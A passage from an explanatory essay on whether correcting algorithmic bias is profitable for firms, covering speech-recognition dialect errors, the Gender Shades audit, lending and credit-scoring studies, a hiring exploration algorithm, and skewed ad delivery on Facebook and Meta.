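The feedback loop is weaker if a company gets its training data from sources other than its users. OpenAI trained its Whisper models on 680,000 hours of recordings collected from the internet, so it does not lose that data when a user quits. A large model may also be able to learn a second accent without getting worse at the first. But the first two rows of the table don't depend on retraining, because if people leave over errors, the company loses customers even when its model never changes.

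### Whether customers actually leave

Hashimoto and colleagues also tried to measure how real people respond. They built autocomplete systems and had online workers use them to copy out tweets in either African American English or standard American English, then asked whether the workers would keep using the system. The researchers fed the 1,000 responses into the retention model. For African American English, robust training raised the estimated share of users who stayed from 70% to 85%, with only a slight decrease for standard English.

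This is weak evidence about customers, because the researchers assigned each worker a dialect and nobody had a real product to abandon. The answers also seemed to depend on more than the error rate, since people valued correct guesses of slang more than correct guesses of common words.

In *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) surveyed 215 speakers of underrepresented dialects in Atlanta, the Gulf Coast, Miami Beach and Tucson. Of these, 49.8% said they stopped using voice technology when it failed to understand them, ranging from 36% on the Gulf Coast to 80% in Tucson. But all respondents also reported using voice technology regularly, so many who stopped had probably given up on one task or product rather than the technology as a whole.

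Even more people, 82.8%, repeated themselves. Many also spoke louder or more slowly, and one Gulf Coast participant said, "I put on my white voice when I use it". These customers make up for much of the fault with their own time and effort, while the company keeps their business. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021) found in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* that recognition errors made African American users feel othered. This is a harm, but it doesn't appear in a company's accounts unless people act on it.

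Liang and Wassink cite a study by Pospisil and colleagues in which about 76% of people who found voice assistants too much trouble would never return to them. That suggests companies lose some customers permanently. Neither that study nor the survey, which had no comparison group of people with standard accents, shows how many more customers a company loses in one group than in another.

Customers can stop using a feature without leaving the company that makes it. In Scientific American's *Speech Recognition Tech Is Yet Another Example of Bias*, a writer says she stopped using Siri because of its errors. Siri comes with the iPhone, so Apple loses little unless she also changes phones.

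Other people can't switch products because somebody else chose the one they use. *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*, a review, describes a test of an Amazon transcription service on recordings of home-care patients. The median word error rate was 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients. Any pressure on Amazon would have to come from the health-care provider, which might not notice the difference.

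None of these studies followed customers' accounts over time. Companies could do this with their own records. For example, they could check whether people who often have to repeat a command cancel sooner, and whether those people are more likely to live in places with particular dialects.

### When a group is too small to pay for the repair

Even if customers leave, the firm may lose less than it would spend on fixing the product. Radio has a similar problem. A station costs roughly the same to run whether it has many listeners or few, so a small audience may not get one. In *Preference Externalities* (1999), the economist Joel Waldfogel found that American radio markets with more Black residents had more stations aimed at Black listeners, and that Black residents listened more. A larger white population did not help Black listeners and may have reduced their choice.

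According to Knowledge at Wharton, what Waldfogel calls "the tyranny of the market" arises when fixed costs are high and groups of customers want different things. Both conditions can hold in speech recognition. To serve a new accent well, a company has to collect recordings, retrain the model and test it, which costs about the same for 20,000 speakers as for two million.

Suppose a product works badly for 200,000 users and a repair costs $3 million. Without the repair, 5% of them would leave, and the company earns $100 a year from each customer after costs. The repair then saves 200,000 × 0.05 × $100, or $1 million a year, and pays for itself in three years. In general,

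payback in years = C / (N × d × m)

where C is the cost of the repair, N is the number of affected users, d is the share who would otherwise leave, and m is the annual margin per customer.

| Case | Affected users | Would leave | Annual margin | Saved per year | Payback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 200,000 | 5% | $100 | $1 million | 3 years |
| Larger group | 2,000,000 | 5% | $100 | $10 million | Under 4 months |
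| Smaller group | 20,000 | 5% | $100 | $100,000 | 30 years |
| Low margin | 200,000 | 5% | $10 | $100,000 | 30 years |
| No good rival | 200,000 | 1% | $100 | $200,000 | 15 years |
| Much better rival | 200,000 | 20% | $100 | $4 million | 9 months |

A company that wants its money back within three years would make the repair in only three of these six cases, though the product may be just as bad for each person affected in the other three.

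The timing of departures matters too. The starting example assumes that 10,000 people leave at once and nobody leaves after that. If 5% of the remaining users left every year, the repair would pay for itself in just over two years.

Dissatisfied customers are more likely to leave if a competitor's product works better for them. In the 2020 tests, switching from Apple's service to Microsoft's would have reduced the word error rate from 45% to 27% for a Black customer and from 23% to 15% for a white customer. Apple therefore had a greater risk of losing Black customers to a competitor. But Microsoft's service still made nearly twice as many errors for Black speakers as for white ones. As long as every company has a similar gap, competition puts little pressure on any of them to close it.

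The formula leaves out new customers. If the repair also attracted 10,000 people who had never used the product, it would bring in another $1 million a year, and the payback period in the starting example would fall to a year and a half. New customers may be the larger benefit for languages the product doesn't yet support.

Marginal Revolution's *The Tyranny of the Market* (2007) disputes Waldfogel's pessimism because satellite and internet radio can reach listeners whom local stations neglect. Waldfogel had suggested that such technologies could help, since they let a company combine small local audiences into a large one. The same applies to software, as 20,000 speakers of a dialect in one city may belong to a group of millions worldwide. Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel (2014), in *Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities*, also caution that less variety for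 minorities does not by itself show that the market is failing, because a product with a high fixed cost benefits more people if it suits a large group.

Fixing an existing product can also be cheaper than building a new one. *TRIDENT* (2025), which proposes a system for emergency calls in the Caribbean, cites work by Madden and colleagues, who found that OpenAI's Whisper Large model had a word error rate of 89% on Jamaican Patois. They collected about 43 hours of Patois recordings and trained a smaller Whisper model further on them. That model had an error rate of 30%.

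Each further improvement takes more data. Madden and colleagues estimated that the error rate is proportional to D^−0.269, where D is the amount of training data. Doubling the data reduces errors by about 17%, and halving the error rate takes about 13 times as much data. A company may therefore profit from making a product usable for a small group, but not from making it work as well for that group as for everyone else.

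In the starting example, 190,000 of the 200,000 affected users would stay even without the repair. If the repair were worth $20 a year to each of the 200,000, it would be worth $4 million a year to them in total, but the company would gain only $1 million. The company could try to charge for the repair. In Liang and Wassink's survey, 63.3% said they would pay for speech recognition that understood diverse dialects better, though people often don't buy things they say they would pay for. Charging would also make speakers of some dialects pay extra for what other customers already get.

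### What companies did after Gender Shades

Companies sometimes fix products without evidence that customers are leaving. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labels faces as male or female. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Darker-skinned women appeared in 21.3% of the photographs but accounted for at least 61% of each company's errors.

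The researchers sent the companies their results in December 2017 and published them with the companies' names in February 2018. All three companies released new versions within seven months of receiving the results. In August 2018, researchers repeated the test on the same photographs and added two more companies.

| Company | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
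|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | – | 6.6% | – | 22.5% |
| Amazon | – | 8.7% | – | 31.4% |

*Share of faces labelled with the wrong gender.*

The companies' products became more accurate overall, mostly because they made fewer errors on photographs of darker-skinned women. Error rates for lighter-skinned men, which were already below 1%, stayed the same or fell slightly, so the companies did not narrow the gap by making the products worse for this group. A buyer whose photographs included fewer darker-skinned women would see a smaller gain in overall accuracy.

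In IBM's own test, the error rate for darker-skinned women was 3.5%, much lower than in the outside test. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%. A buyer who relied on IBM's figure would have underestimated the error rate in ordinary use.

This case is good evidence that companies can repair such faults quickly, but it does little to support claim 3. The companies sold the software to developers, so most of the people in the photographs were not customers, and the results don't show that developers had been leaving. The audit probably worked because it made the fault public and let buyers compare named competitors. In the first section's terms, it raised q (the chance that somebody detects and publicises a disparity) to 1. The companies that the first audit had not named did worse in 2018, which fits this explanation, but nobody had measured their earlier error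 rates, so they may have been improving too.

Better accuracy did not guarantee continued sales of facial recognition. In June 2020, during protests against racism in the United States, IBM stopped selling the technology, and Microsoft and Amazon suspended sales to the police.

### Selling an inclusive camera

A company can also treat better service for a neglected group as a selling point. Google did this with Real Tone, a set of changes to its Pixel 6 phone camera and Google Photos that makes pictures of people with darker skin more accurate. In an award entry, Google (2022) says photographers and other image experts took thousands of portraits, which made its image data 25 times more diverse. Google then improved how the camera detects faces and sets exposure and colour balance. The work took about four years, from the first conversations in November 2017 to the launch in autumn 2021.

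Google reports that the launch and its advertising campaign increased "consideration" by 8% and "purchase intent" by 7%. These measure whether people would think about buying a phone or plan to buy one. The entry gives no sales figures and doesn't specify whether the increases are relative or in percentage points. If 10% of people had planned to buy a Pixel, a relative increase of 7% would bring that to 10.7%, and an increase of 7 points would bring it to 17%.

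In a second entry, Google says many people buy the phone for its camera, but the results it lists are 70 million views and impressions for the campaign's films and positive reactions from communities of color. Google still promotes Real Tone in its online store, which suggests it considers the feature useful for marketing.

Without sales data, nobody outside Google can tell whether Real Tone made money. Sales data alone would not be enough, because the Pixel 6 also had a new design and processor, and the advertising might have raised sales even if the camera had not improved. A better test would check whether Pixel sales grew more among people with darker skin than among other buyers, and whether any extra profit exceeded the cost of developing Real Tone.

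## When biased decisions lose money in lending and hiring

The best evidence for claim 3 comes from firms that turn away good customers or workers. To measure what these firms lose, researchers have to work out how much money the rejected applicants would have brought in.

### Becker's argument

In *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), the economist Gary Becker treated prejudice as a preference that a firm will give up profit to satisfy. Economists call this taste-based discrimination. Suppose a lender approves any native-born applicant whose loan should at least break even, but dislikes immigrants and lends to them only if it expects a profit of at least £50. If it refuses an immigrant whose loan would earn £30, it gives up that profit.

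A rival without the prejudice can make that loan and keep the £30. Competition should erode taste-based discrimination, because unprejudiced firms earn more and take the customers that prejudiced firms refuse. The same argument applies to mistaken beliefs, since a lender that wrongly believes immigrants are unprofitable refuses the same people and loses the same money. The argument doesn't apply to statistical discrimination, in which a firm uses group membership as an accurate predictor and may profit from doing so.

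In *Technological Innovation and Discrimination in Household Finance*, Morse and Pence (2020) argue that replacing human discretion with algorithms reduces taste-based discrimination, but that the algorithms' complexity and opacity can make statistical discrimination easier. Because software has no dislikes of its own, the business case for a firm that already uses a model depends mostly on finding the model's mistakes.

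### The outcome test

Becker's model also provides a test for bias that compares marginal applicants, the people at the line between acceptance and rejection. If a lender applies one standard to everyone, marginal applicants from every group should be equally profitable. In the example, the lender earns £50 from the marginal immigrant and nothing from the marginal native-born applicant, so it is holding immigrants to a standard £50 higher.

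Comparing a lender's average profit from different groups can suggest bias where there is none. Suppose an unprejudiced lender approves everyone whose loan should at least break even. It earns an average of £200 from each native-born borrower, because many of them are very safe, and £100 from each immigrant borrower. An auditor who compared these averages would conclude that the lender was too strict with native-born applicants, even though it applied the same standard to both groups. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality.

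To avoid it, researchers need to know which borrowers were nearly refused, and a lender's records don't usually show that.

### A British lender that refused profitable immigrants

In *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (2021), Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues found a way to identify them. They studied a British company that made small, short-term loans to people with poor credit, at an average annual interest rate of 663%. Their data covered 45,507 first-time applications made in its branches between 2012 and 2014.

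An employee called a loan examiner decided each application on the spot. The examiner could approve or refuse it but could not change the amount or the interest rate. Each branch assigned applicants to examiners by a blind rotation, so chance determined whether an applicant got a lenient examiner or a strict one. (Immigrants usually saw an examiner from the same background, and the rotation worked within that group.)

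The method works like this, with invented numbers:

1. Two examiners each see 100 similar applicants. The strict one lends to 60 and the lenient one to 70.
2. The strict examiner's loans earn £13,000 in total and the lenient examiner's earn £15,000.
3. The ten extra loans account for the extra £2,000, so each marginal loan earned £200.
4. The researcher repeats the calculation for each group and compares the results.

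Dobbie and colleagues did this statistically with 254 examiners. They had to assume that a lenient examiner would approve anyone a strict one would, and they found no evidence against this when they checked. They measured long-run profit as everything a customer paid the lender, on the first loan and any later ones, minus everything the lender paid out.

The lender made £197 on each marginal native-born applicant and £570 more on each marginal immigrant applicant. It made £347 more on each marginal older applicant than on each marginal younger one, and about the same on marginal women and men. Comparing average profits would have shown gaps of only £102 for immigrants and £88 for older people, and would have wrongly suggested a bias against women.

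### Why the examiners got it wrong

Prejudice is an unlikely explanation, since immigrants usually dealt with examiners from their own background. Dobbie and colleagues blame the examiners' bonus, which rose with the number of loans they made and fell with the number that defaulted in the first few months. The bonus was in effect a proxy for the lender's profit, most of which came later, from customers who topped up their loans or borrowed again over the next year or two.

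Suppose a customer with a long-run profit of π adds βπ, on average, to the short-run result that the bonus rewards. An examiner who receives b for each pound of that result, and wants at least t to approve a loan, will approve when

bβπ ≥ t

The marginal applicant's long-run profit is therefore t / (bβ). If t / b is £100, and β is 0.5 for native-born applicants and 0.125 for immigrants, the marginal native-born applicant earns the lender £200 and the marginal immigrant earns it £800. The examiner treats both groups alike by the measure that determines the bonus, but the lender still loses good customers.

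Immigrant and older applicants did have a lower β. At the same predicted risk of early default, predicted profits were £38 higher for immigrants than for native-born applicants, and £24 higher for older applicants than for younger ones. Dobbie and colleagues suggest that these groups missed early payments more often because they had less cash to fall back on, but were still good customers in the long run.

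When the researchers repeated the outcome test with early default instead of profit, they found no significant bias. Marginal immigrants were 2.5 percentage points less likely to default than marginal native-born applicants. Marginal older applicants were 14.4 percentage points less likely to default than younger ones, but that estimate is imprecise enough to be due to chance. Some other bias against older people could still have remained.

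The examiners were good at the task their bonus rewarded. The second most lenient fifth of examiners rejected 8.5 percentage points more applicants than the most lenient fifth. These extra rejections lowered the default rate by 2.3 points, but they also lowered long-run profit by £29 per applicant, a worse result than rejecting the same number of people at random.

Competition did not seem to reduce the bias against immigrants, which was about as large in London, where many such lenders compete, as in smaller cities. Becker's argument assumes that a firm's decisions serve either its profits or its prejudices, but these decisions served the examiners' bonuses. The lender could not easily have tied their pay to long-run profit, because staff turnover was 62% over six months.

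### What a machine-learning rule would have earned

Dobbie and colleagues then trained a model to predict each applicant's long-run profit. They estimated that the lender would earn £163 (61%) more per applicant if the model made the marginal decisions. Averaged over all applicants, the gain was £55 (21%). The model showed no sign of bias by nationality, age or sex.

These gains are among the largest that supporters of the business case can cite, but they come from replacing human examiners rather than from making an existing model fairer. They also depend on what the model is trained to predict. The examiners were already nearly as good as a machine-learning model at avoiding early defaults, so a model trained to predict early default would probably have turned away many of the same immigrants.

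Little of the gain required information about groups. If the lender had used the profit model to choose the extra 8.5% of applicants to refuse, profit would have risen by £38 per applicant. It would still have risen by £33 if the model had left out nationality, age and sex.

The 61% and 21% figures are probably too high. Nobody knows how much the lender would have earned from the applicants it refused, so the researchers used the model's own predictions and assumed they were exactly right. The profit measure also leaves out the cost of running the loans.

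The immigrants might not have been better off either. The loans charged 663% interest, more than a third of first loans ended in default, and Dobbie and colleagues say the effects of high-cost credit on borrowers' welfare are largely unknown. A lender can profit from treating a group more equally even if the group doesn't benefit.

### Credit scores that say less about some borrowers

A lender can pass the outcome test and still refuse good borrowers because it knows too little about them. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) studied American mortgages using the credit records of 50 million people. They found that VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, ranked minority and low-income applicants 7% to 9% less accurately, as measured by AUROC.

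The mortgage lenders did not appear prejudiced. American regulators periodically examine whether banks lend enough in poorer areas, and banks lend more just before an examination. Blattner and Nelson used those extra loans to identify marginal borrowers. About 6.9% of marginal minority borrowers defaulted, compared with 6.3% of other marginal borrowers, and the difference was too small to indicate bias.

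Imprecise scores can lose a lender money even if they are right on average. Suppose a lender earns $1,000 on a repaid loan and loses $3,000 on a default, so it requires a 75% chance of repayment. It has 100 applicants, whose average chance is 65%. With a precise score, it can identify 50 applicants with a 90% chance and 50 with a 40% chance, so it approves the first 50 and expects to earn $30,000. With a noisy score, it can only sort them into 50 with a 70% chance and 50 with a 60% chance, so it approves nobody and loses that profit.

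Most of the noise came from the credit records, not from how the scoring model used them. Blattner and Nelson trained a separate model for each group and gave disadvantaged groups more weight in training, but neither change did much to close the accuracy gap. Differences in the records, such as few past loans or a short credit history, explained about half of the gap.

In a simulated market where the score was equally precise for everyone, the approval rate for minority applicants rose by 8 percentage points from about 35%, closing about half of the gap with other applicants. Nearly half of the increase came from lenders no longer refusing people who were worth lending to. For low-income applicants, the approval rate rose by only 0.8 points, partly because the more precise score also exposed bad loans that lenders had been approving.

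This is good evidence that the market wastes opportunities, but not that a lender would profit by fixing the problem. The simulation assumes that competition drives lenders' profits to zero both before and after the change, so borrowers get the benefit. Better software also can't add to an applicant's credit history. Somebody has to lend to people with thin records first, and that lender bears the losses on the bad loans, while rivals can see the good borrowers' new records and compete for their business.

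### Lending models that can't see gender

Some lenders lose money because their models lack information they could easily collect. For *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022) trained lending models on public data from Home Credit, an international consumer lender. They simulated three legal rules: lenders may collect and use gender, as in Singapore; they may collect it but not use it in individual decisions, as in the European Union; or they may do neither, as in the United States.

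In these data, women were better borrowers than otherwise similar men. In INSEAD Knowledge, Ovchinnikov explains why withholding gender from a model harms women. Women tend to have less work experience than men, but a woman with three years of experience may be as reliable as a man with five. A model without gender data treats everyone with three years of experience alike, and because most past borrowers were men, it treats them all much like men.

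Suppose 82% of women and 70% of men with three years of experience would repay, and the lender's threshold is 75%. If four in five past borrowers were men, a model that doesn't use gender gives everyone in this group a score of 72.4%, so the lender refuses them all. The table shows what happens to 80 men and 20 women from this group, with the same profit and loss per loan as before.

| Model | Approved | Profit |
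|---|---|---|
| Gender withheld | Nobody | $0 |
| Gender used | 20 women | $5,600 |
| Gender withheld, equal numbers of men and women in training data | Everyone | −$10,400 |

Balancing the training data raises the score to 76%, so the women get loans, but so do 80 men who are bad risks. The example is deliberately harsh. In the study, rebalancing reduced discrimination at a cost that varied with the method.

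Kelley and colleagues measured discrimination by comparing repayment rates among approved women and men. Withholding gender from the model increased discrimination by nearly 2.8 times but reduced profit by only about 0.25%. The Smith School of Business adds in its summary, *AI Bias*, that using gender in one simulation reduced women's rejection rate by 30% to 50% and left men's unchanged.

The measure of discrimination covers everyone who got a loan, so it could differ between men and women even if the lender held both to the same standard. Becker's test avoids this weakness. The effect on profit doesn't have this problem either, and it is small. A ban on gender data could seriously harm women while giving lenders little financial reason to object.

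Lenders that can't collect gender data could estimate gender from other information, using a model trained in a country that allows collection. In the study, these estimates were up to 91% accurate, and using them reduced discrimination by almost 70% and raised profit by 0.15%. Kelley and colleagues want the law to let firms collect gender data, at least to measure discrimination. In MIT Technology Review (2019), the law professor Andrew Selbst warned that letting lenders use race and gender would also allow bad actors to discriminate in ways that are hard to police.

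### When accuracy helps one group and hurts another

More accurate predictions don't always favour the group people are worried about. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) applied a version of Becker's test to 79,251 personal loans from an American online lending platform. Software made all approval and pricing decisions. The platform did not record race or gender, so these were estimated, largely from borrowers' names.

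Coots and colleagues could compare average profits because they were testing the platform's interest rates. A lender that sets each rate accurately should earn roughly the same return on every loan, since riskier borrowers pay more. The platform earned 9.1% a year on loans to women and 8.3% on loans to men. It earned 7.7% on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers.

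Women were therefore paying too much for their level of risk, and Black borrowers were paying too little. The platform aimed for a higher return on riskier loans, but that would have made loans to men and Black borrowers more profitable rather than less. Differences in how the groups shopped around for loans didn't explain the gaps either.

The researchers could not see the platform's risk scores, so they built their own model from the same information. Like the platform's model, it did not use race or gender. It overestimated women's risk of default and underestimated Black borrowers' risk. Adding race and gender, which American law does not allow a lender to do, fixed both errors. The change would have raised approval rates by 1.5 percentage points for women and lowered them by 3 points for Black applicants, whose average interest rate would have risen by 0.8 points.

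A lender that cared only about profit would want both corrections, so the business case supports treating women better and Black borrowers worse. That case is weak, though, because adding race and gender raised the model's AUROC only from 0.665 to 0.667, a difference well within the margin of error.

The higher return on women's loans can be a gain for the platform, which earns extra from women who accept the high price. It loses money only if it turns good borrowers away or they find a better offer elsewhere.

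### Hiring people the model is unsure about

A model trained on past hires will tend to favour applicants who resemble them. It may rank other applicants low because its training data included few people like them, and if the employer then doesn't interview those applicants, it never finds out whether the model was right.

In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) tested an algorithm designed to avoid this. They used 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science at a large American company. The company's recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their CVs, and 90% of the interviews still did not lead to a hire.

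A standard algorithm ranks applicants by their estimated chance of being hired if interviewed. The exploration algorithm ranks them by the top of the plausible range for that chance. Suppose the model estimates one applicant's chance at 20%, with a plausible range of 18% to 22%, and another's at 17%, with a range of 7% to 27%. The standard algorithm ranks the first applicant higher, but the exploration algorithm ranks the second higher because 27% is more than 22%.

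After the interview, the algorithm adds the result to its training data. If applicants similar to the second one do badly, the algorithm's estimate for them falls, the range narrows, and it stops choosing them. If they do well, the company has found a source of good employees it would otherwise have missed.

| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic interviewees | Interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
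| Company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard algorithm | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploration algorithm | 24.3% | 27% |

*The hiring rates for the two algorithms are estimates.*

The exploration algorithm was not designed to increase diversity. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants but under 5% of hires, so the model had less data on them and its estimates were less certain. Even a version without access to race, ethnicity or gender selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did.

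The algorithms chose many people whom the company never interviewed, so Li and colleagues estimated their quality in three ways:

- *Interviewed applicants only.* Among these people, the ones whom the algorithms scored highly were much more likely to be hired. The recruiters' preferences had almost no relationship with who was hired.
- *Similar applicants.* The researchers estimated how each uninterviewed applicant would have done from interviewed applicants with similar CVs. This produced the hiring rates in the table. It is a reasonable method here because the recruiters saw little beyond the CV and never met the applicants.
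- *Strict and lenient recruiters.* The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, so the researchers could identify marginal applicants much as Dobbie and colleagues did. Marginal applicants with high exploration scores were more likely to be hired than those with low scores, and also more likely to be Black or Hispanic.

To make ten hires, the company would need about 100 interviews with its recruiters' choices, 37 with the exploration algorithm's and 31 with the standard algorithm's. Switching from the recruiters' choices to the exploration algorithm's would therefore increase diversity and require fewer interviews. A company that already used the standard algorithm would need about six more interviews for every ten hires, although the comparison of marginal applicants found similar improvements from both algorithms. The extra interviews also provide information. In Li and colleagues'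 simulations, exploration helped the algorithm learn about changes in applicant quality over time.

"Quality" here means that the company made an offer and the applicant accepted it. If interviewers were prejudiced, the algorithms would learn to predict their prejudice. Performance ratings and promotion records suggested that the people the algorithms chose did at least as well in the job as those the recruiters chose, but this evidence is weak because Li and colleagues had such records for only a small number of employees. The study also used past records, so no company has shown these gains in practice.

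Employers can now use a language model to rate CVs. An auditor can give the model CVs that differ only in the name and check whether the ratings change. This would reveal unequal treatment, but not whether the employer loses money, because invented applicants have no job performance to measure. To find out, the employer would have to compare the model's ratings of real applicants with their later results, and interview some of those it rated poorly.

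### What the profitable cases share

In all of these cases, some people were better prospects than the firm or its model estimated. More accurate information about them would benefit both them and the firm, at least where the firm could keep the gain. None of the improvements required the firm to accept worse predictions to make groups more equal.

The gain was larger for firms that had been making worse decisions. The British lender, whose examiners were working towards the wrong target, gained a lot, as did the employer, whose recruiters were hardly better than chance at picking people it would hire. A lender that already had a good machine-learning model and lacked only data on applicants' gender gained about a quarter of one per cent. A firm that already uses a reasonably accurate model should expect a gain closer to the smaller figure.

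A lender can check whether it is missing good customers by approving a small random sample of applicants just below its threshold. If people from one group repay noticeably more often than others with the same score, the lender can work out how much profit it has been giving up. The cost of the test is the money lost on bad loans in the sample.

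## When unequal treatment is profitable

The firms in the previous section lost money because they, or their models, misjudged people. A firm can also treat groups unequally while judging them correctly, and equal treatment may then reduce its profit.

### Statistical discrimination

Employers can't observe how productive an applicant will be, so they rely on imperfect signs such as test scores. In 1972 the economist Edmund Phelps pointed out that an employer can improve its guess by also using the average for the applicant's group. If scores and output follow bell curves and use the same scale, the best estimate is

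estimated output = r × score + (1 − r) × group average

where r is the test's reliability, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a perfect measure. The less reliable the test, the more weight the group average gets.

Suppose r is 0.5, average output is 60 in group A and 50 in group B, and each worker costs the employer 56. A hundred applicants score 58, 50 from each group. Their estimated output is 59 in group A and 54 in group B.

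| Employer's policy | Hired | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the group | 50 from A, 50 from B | 50 |
| Use the group | 50 from A | 150 |

An employer that ignores group membership expects an average output of 56.5 and hires everyone. Using group membership triples its profit. Some of the 50 people it then rejects would have produced more than 56, but the employer can't identify them from the test. The estimates that use group membership also pass Cleary's test, because people with the same estimate produce the same amount on average, regardless of group.

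Competition erodes prejudice because rivals can profit by hiring the good workers a prejudiced employer turns away. Here, a rival that hired the 50 rejected applicants would lose 2 on each. It could profit only if it had a better test that could pick out the productive ones.

In 1973 another economist, Kenneth Arrow, showed that employers' beliefs about workers can be self-fulfilling. Suppose training costs a worker $4,000, and a good job is worth $10,000 to her. In group A, training raises the chance of getting the job by 50 percentage points, which is worth $5,000, so people train. Employers discount the qualifications of group B, so training raises the chance by only 30 points, which is worth $3,000, and people don't train. Group B ends up less productive, as employers expected, even if the two groups started out identical.

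One employer can't change this alone, because workers decide whether to train based on how they expect the whole job market to treat them. When unfairness leaves workers with fewer skills, workers and employers share the loss, and very little of it appears in any single firm's accounts.

### A careers advertisement that more men saw

An advertiser can reach groups unequally without trying to or knowing anything about the people who see its ads. In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2018) worked with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). They ran the same Facebook ad, "Information about STEM careers", in 191 countries and asked Facebook to show it to both men and women aged 18 or over. The website offered at most 20 cents per click, but later raised its offer to no more than 60 cents in 29 countries where the ad reached too few people.

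| Age | Views by men | Views by women | Extra views by men | Clicks per 1,000 views, men | Clicks per 1,000 views, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 746,719 | 649,590 | 15% | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 25–34 | 662,996 | 495,996 | 34% | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 35–44 | 412,457 | 283,596 | 45% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 45–54 | 307,701 | 224,809 | 37% | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 55–64 | 209,608 | 176,454 | 19% | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 65+ | 192,317 | 153,470 | 25% | 1.6 | 2.1 |
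| All | 2,531,798 | 1,983,915 | 28% | 1.4 | 1.8 |

Women who saw the ad clicked more often than men did, so lack of interest doesn't explain the gap. Women also used Facebook at least as actively as men, so they weren't harder to find there. Lambrecht and Tucker also checked whether the algorithm had picked up local prejudice, but the gap was no larger in countries where fewer women worked or went to school.

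The remaining factor was price. Facebook sells each view in an auction and suggests bids that have a good chance of winning. These bids averaged 45 cents and were about 5 cents higher to reach women than to reach men. For women aged 25 to 44, the difference was roughly 10 to 13 cents.

The website nevertheless paid almost exactly the same for women's clicks as for men's, about 12 cents. This can happen when an advertiser caps its bids. Suppose other advertisers outbid the website in 25% of auctions for men and 40% for women. It then reaches 75 men for every 60 women, and it never pays the higher prices because it loses those auctions.

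Retailers may be bidding more for women's attention. Lambrecht and Tucker obtained data from an online shop selling goods such as coat racks and picture frames, and found that women who clicked on its ads were more likely than men to buy. A shop like this can afford to pay more to show its ads to women, and the careers website then loses those views.

Becker's unprejudiced employer profits because the people whom others avoid are cheap to hire, but women are expensive to reach with ads because other advertisers want to reach them too. An advertiser that only wants cheap clicks therefore has no financial reason to correct the imbalance. In Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*, Tucker says the same problem would affect ads for housing, insurance and health care.

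Lambrecht and Tucker call their evidence on price "suggestive rather than conclusive" because they could not see the auctions. When they ran similar ads in the United States on Google's display network, Instagram and Twitter, men again saw them more often. On Instagram, the ad had 9,595 views from men and 1,560 from women, and a click cost $0.95 from a man and $1.74 from a woman. But men also clicked more often there, so price may not have been the only cause. In *STEM and teens*, Cecere, Jean and colleagues (2019) found that girls saw an ad aimed at high-school students less often than boys did, even though both cost the same to reach.

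### Predictions about who will click

Another possible cause is the platform's own predictions. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses to rank the ads competing for a view:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Suppose an ad bids $1 per click, and Meta predicts that 2% of men and 1% of women will click. Leaving quality aside, the ad is worth 2 cents when shown to a man and 1 cent when shown to a woman. If a rival ad is worth 1.5 cents for everyone, the first ad will reach only men.

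Ali and colleagues tested this on Facebook in *Discrimination through optimization* (2019). They bought ads with inclusive targeting and found that both the budget and the content affected who saw them. With the same target audience, ads for lumber industry jobs were shown to an audience that was about 90% male, and ads for supermarket cashier jobs to one that was about 85% female. The researchers also made some pictures almost transparent, so that software could detect them but people could not. The skew remained, so it came from Facebook's automated reading of the picture and not from users' reactions.

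Such predictions can be profitable if they are right. In the example above, 10,000 views by men alone would produce 200 clicks, while an even split would produce 150. More generally, if groups respond at different rates, equal delivery lowers performance even when every prediction is accurate, according to simulation work by Baumann and colleagues cited in *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026).

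Some advertisers do want equal delivery. Corpus and Koenecke worked with an American state agency that used Google ads to promote help for small businesses. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally, partly because women owned fewer of the state's businesses, but its 2024 ads consistently went to more men than women. The researchers replaced a single campaign with separate ones, including one for people whose sex Google had not inferred. This reduced the skew and cost more than ignoring sex, but less than targeting only men and women. Lambrecht and Tucker had tried separate campaigns for their careers ad, but Facebook rejected them because its rules against discrimination barred job ads aimed at one sex.

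### What Meta changed

In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, alleging that its system for delivering housing ads discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics. Meta settled within days. According to the Justice Department's summary of the case, the company agreed to stop offering housing advertisers a tool that found people similar to their existing customers, build a "variance reduction system" and pay a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act.

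The system compares an ad's actual audience with its eligible audience, meaning the people who fit the advertiser's targeting and have recently seen any ad on Meta. For sex, the variance is

½ × (|eligible share of men − actual share of men| + |eligible share of women − actual share of women|)

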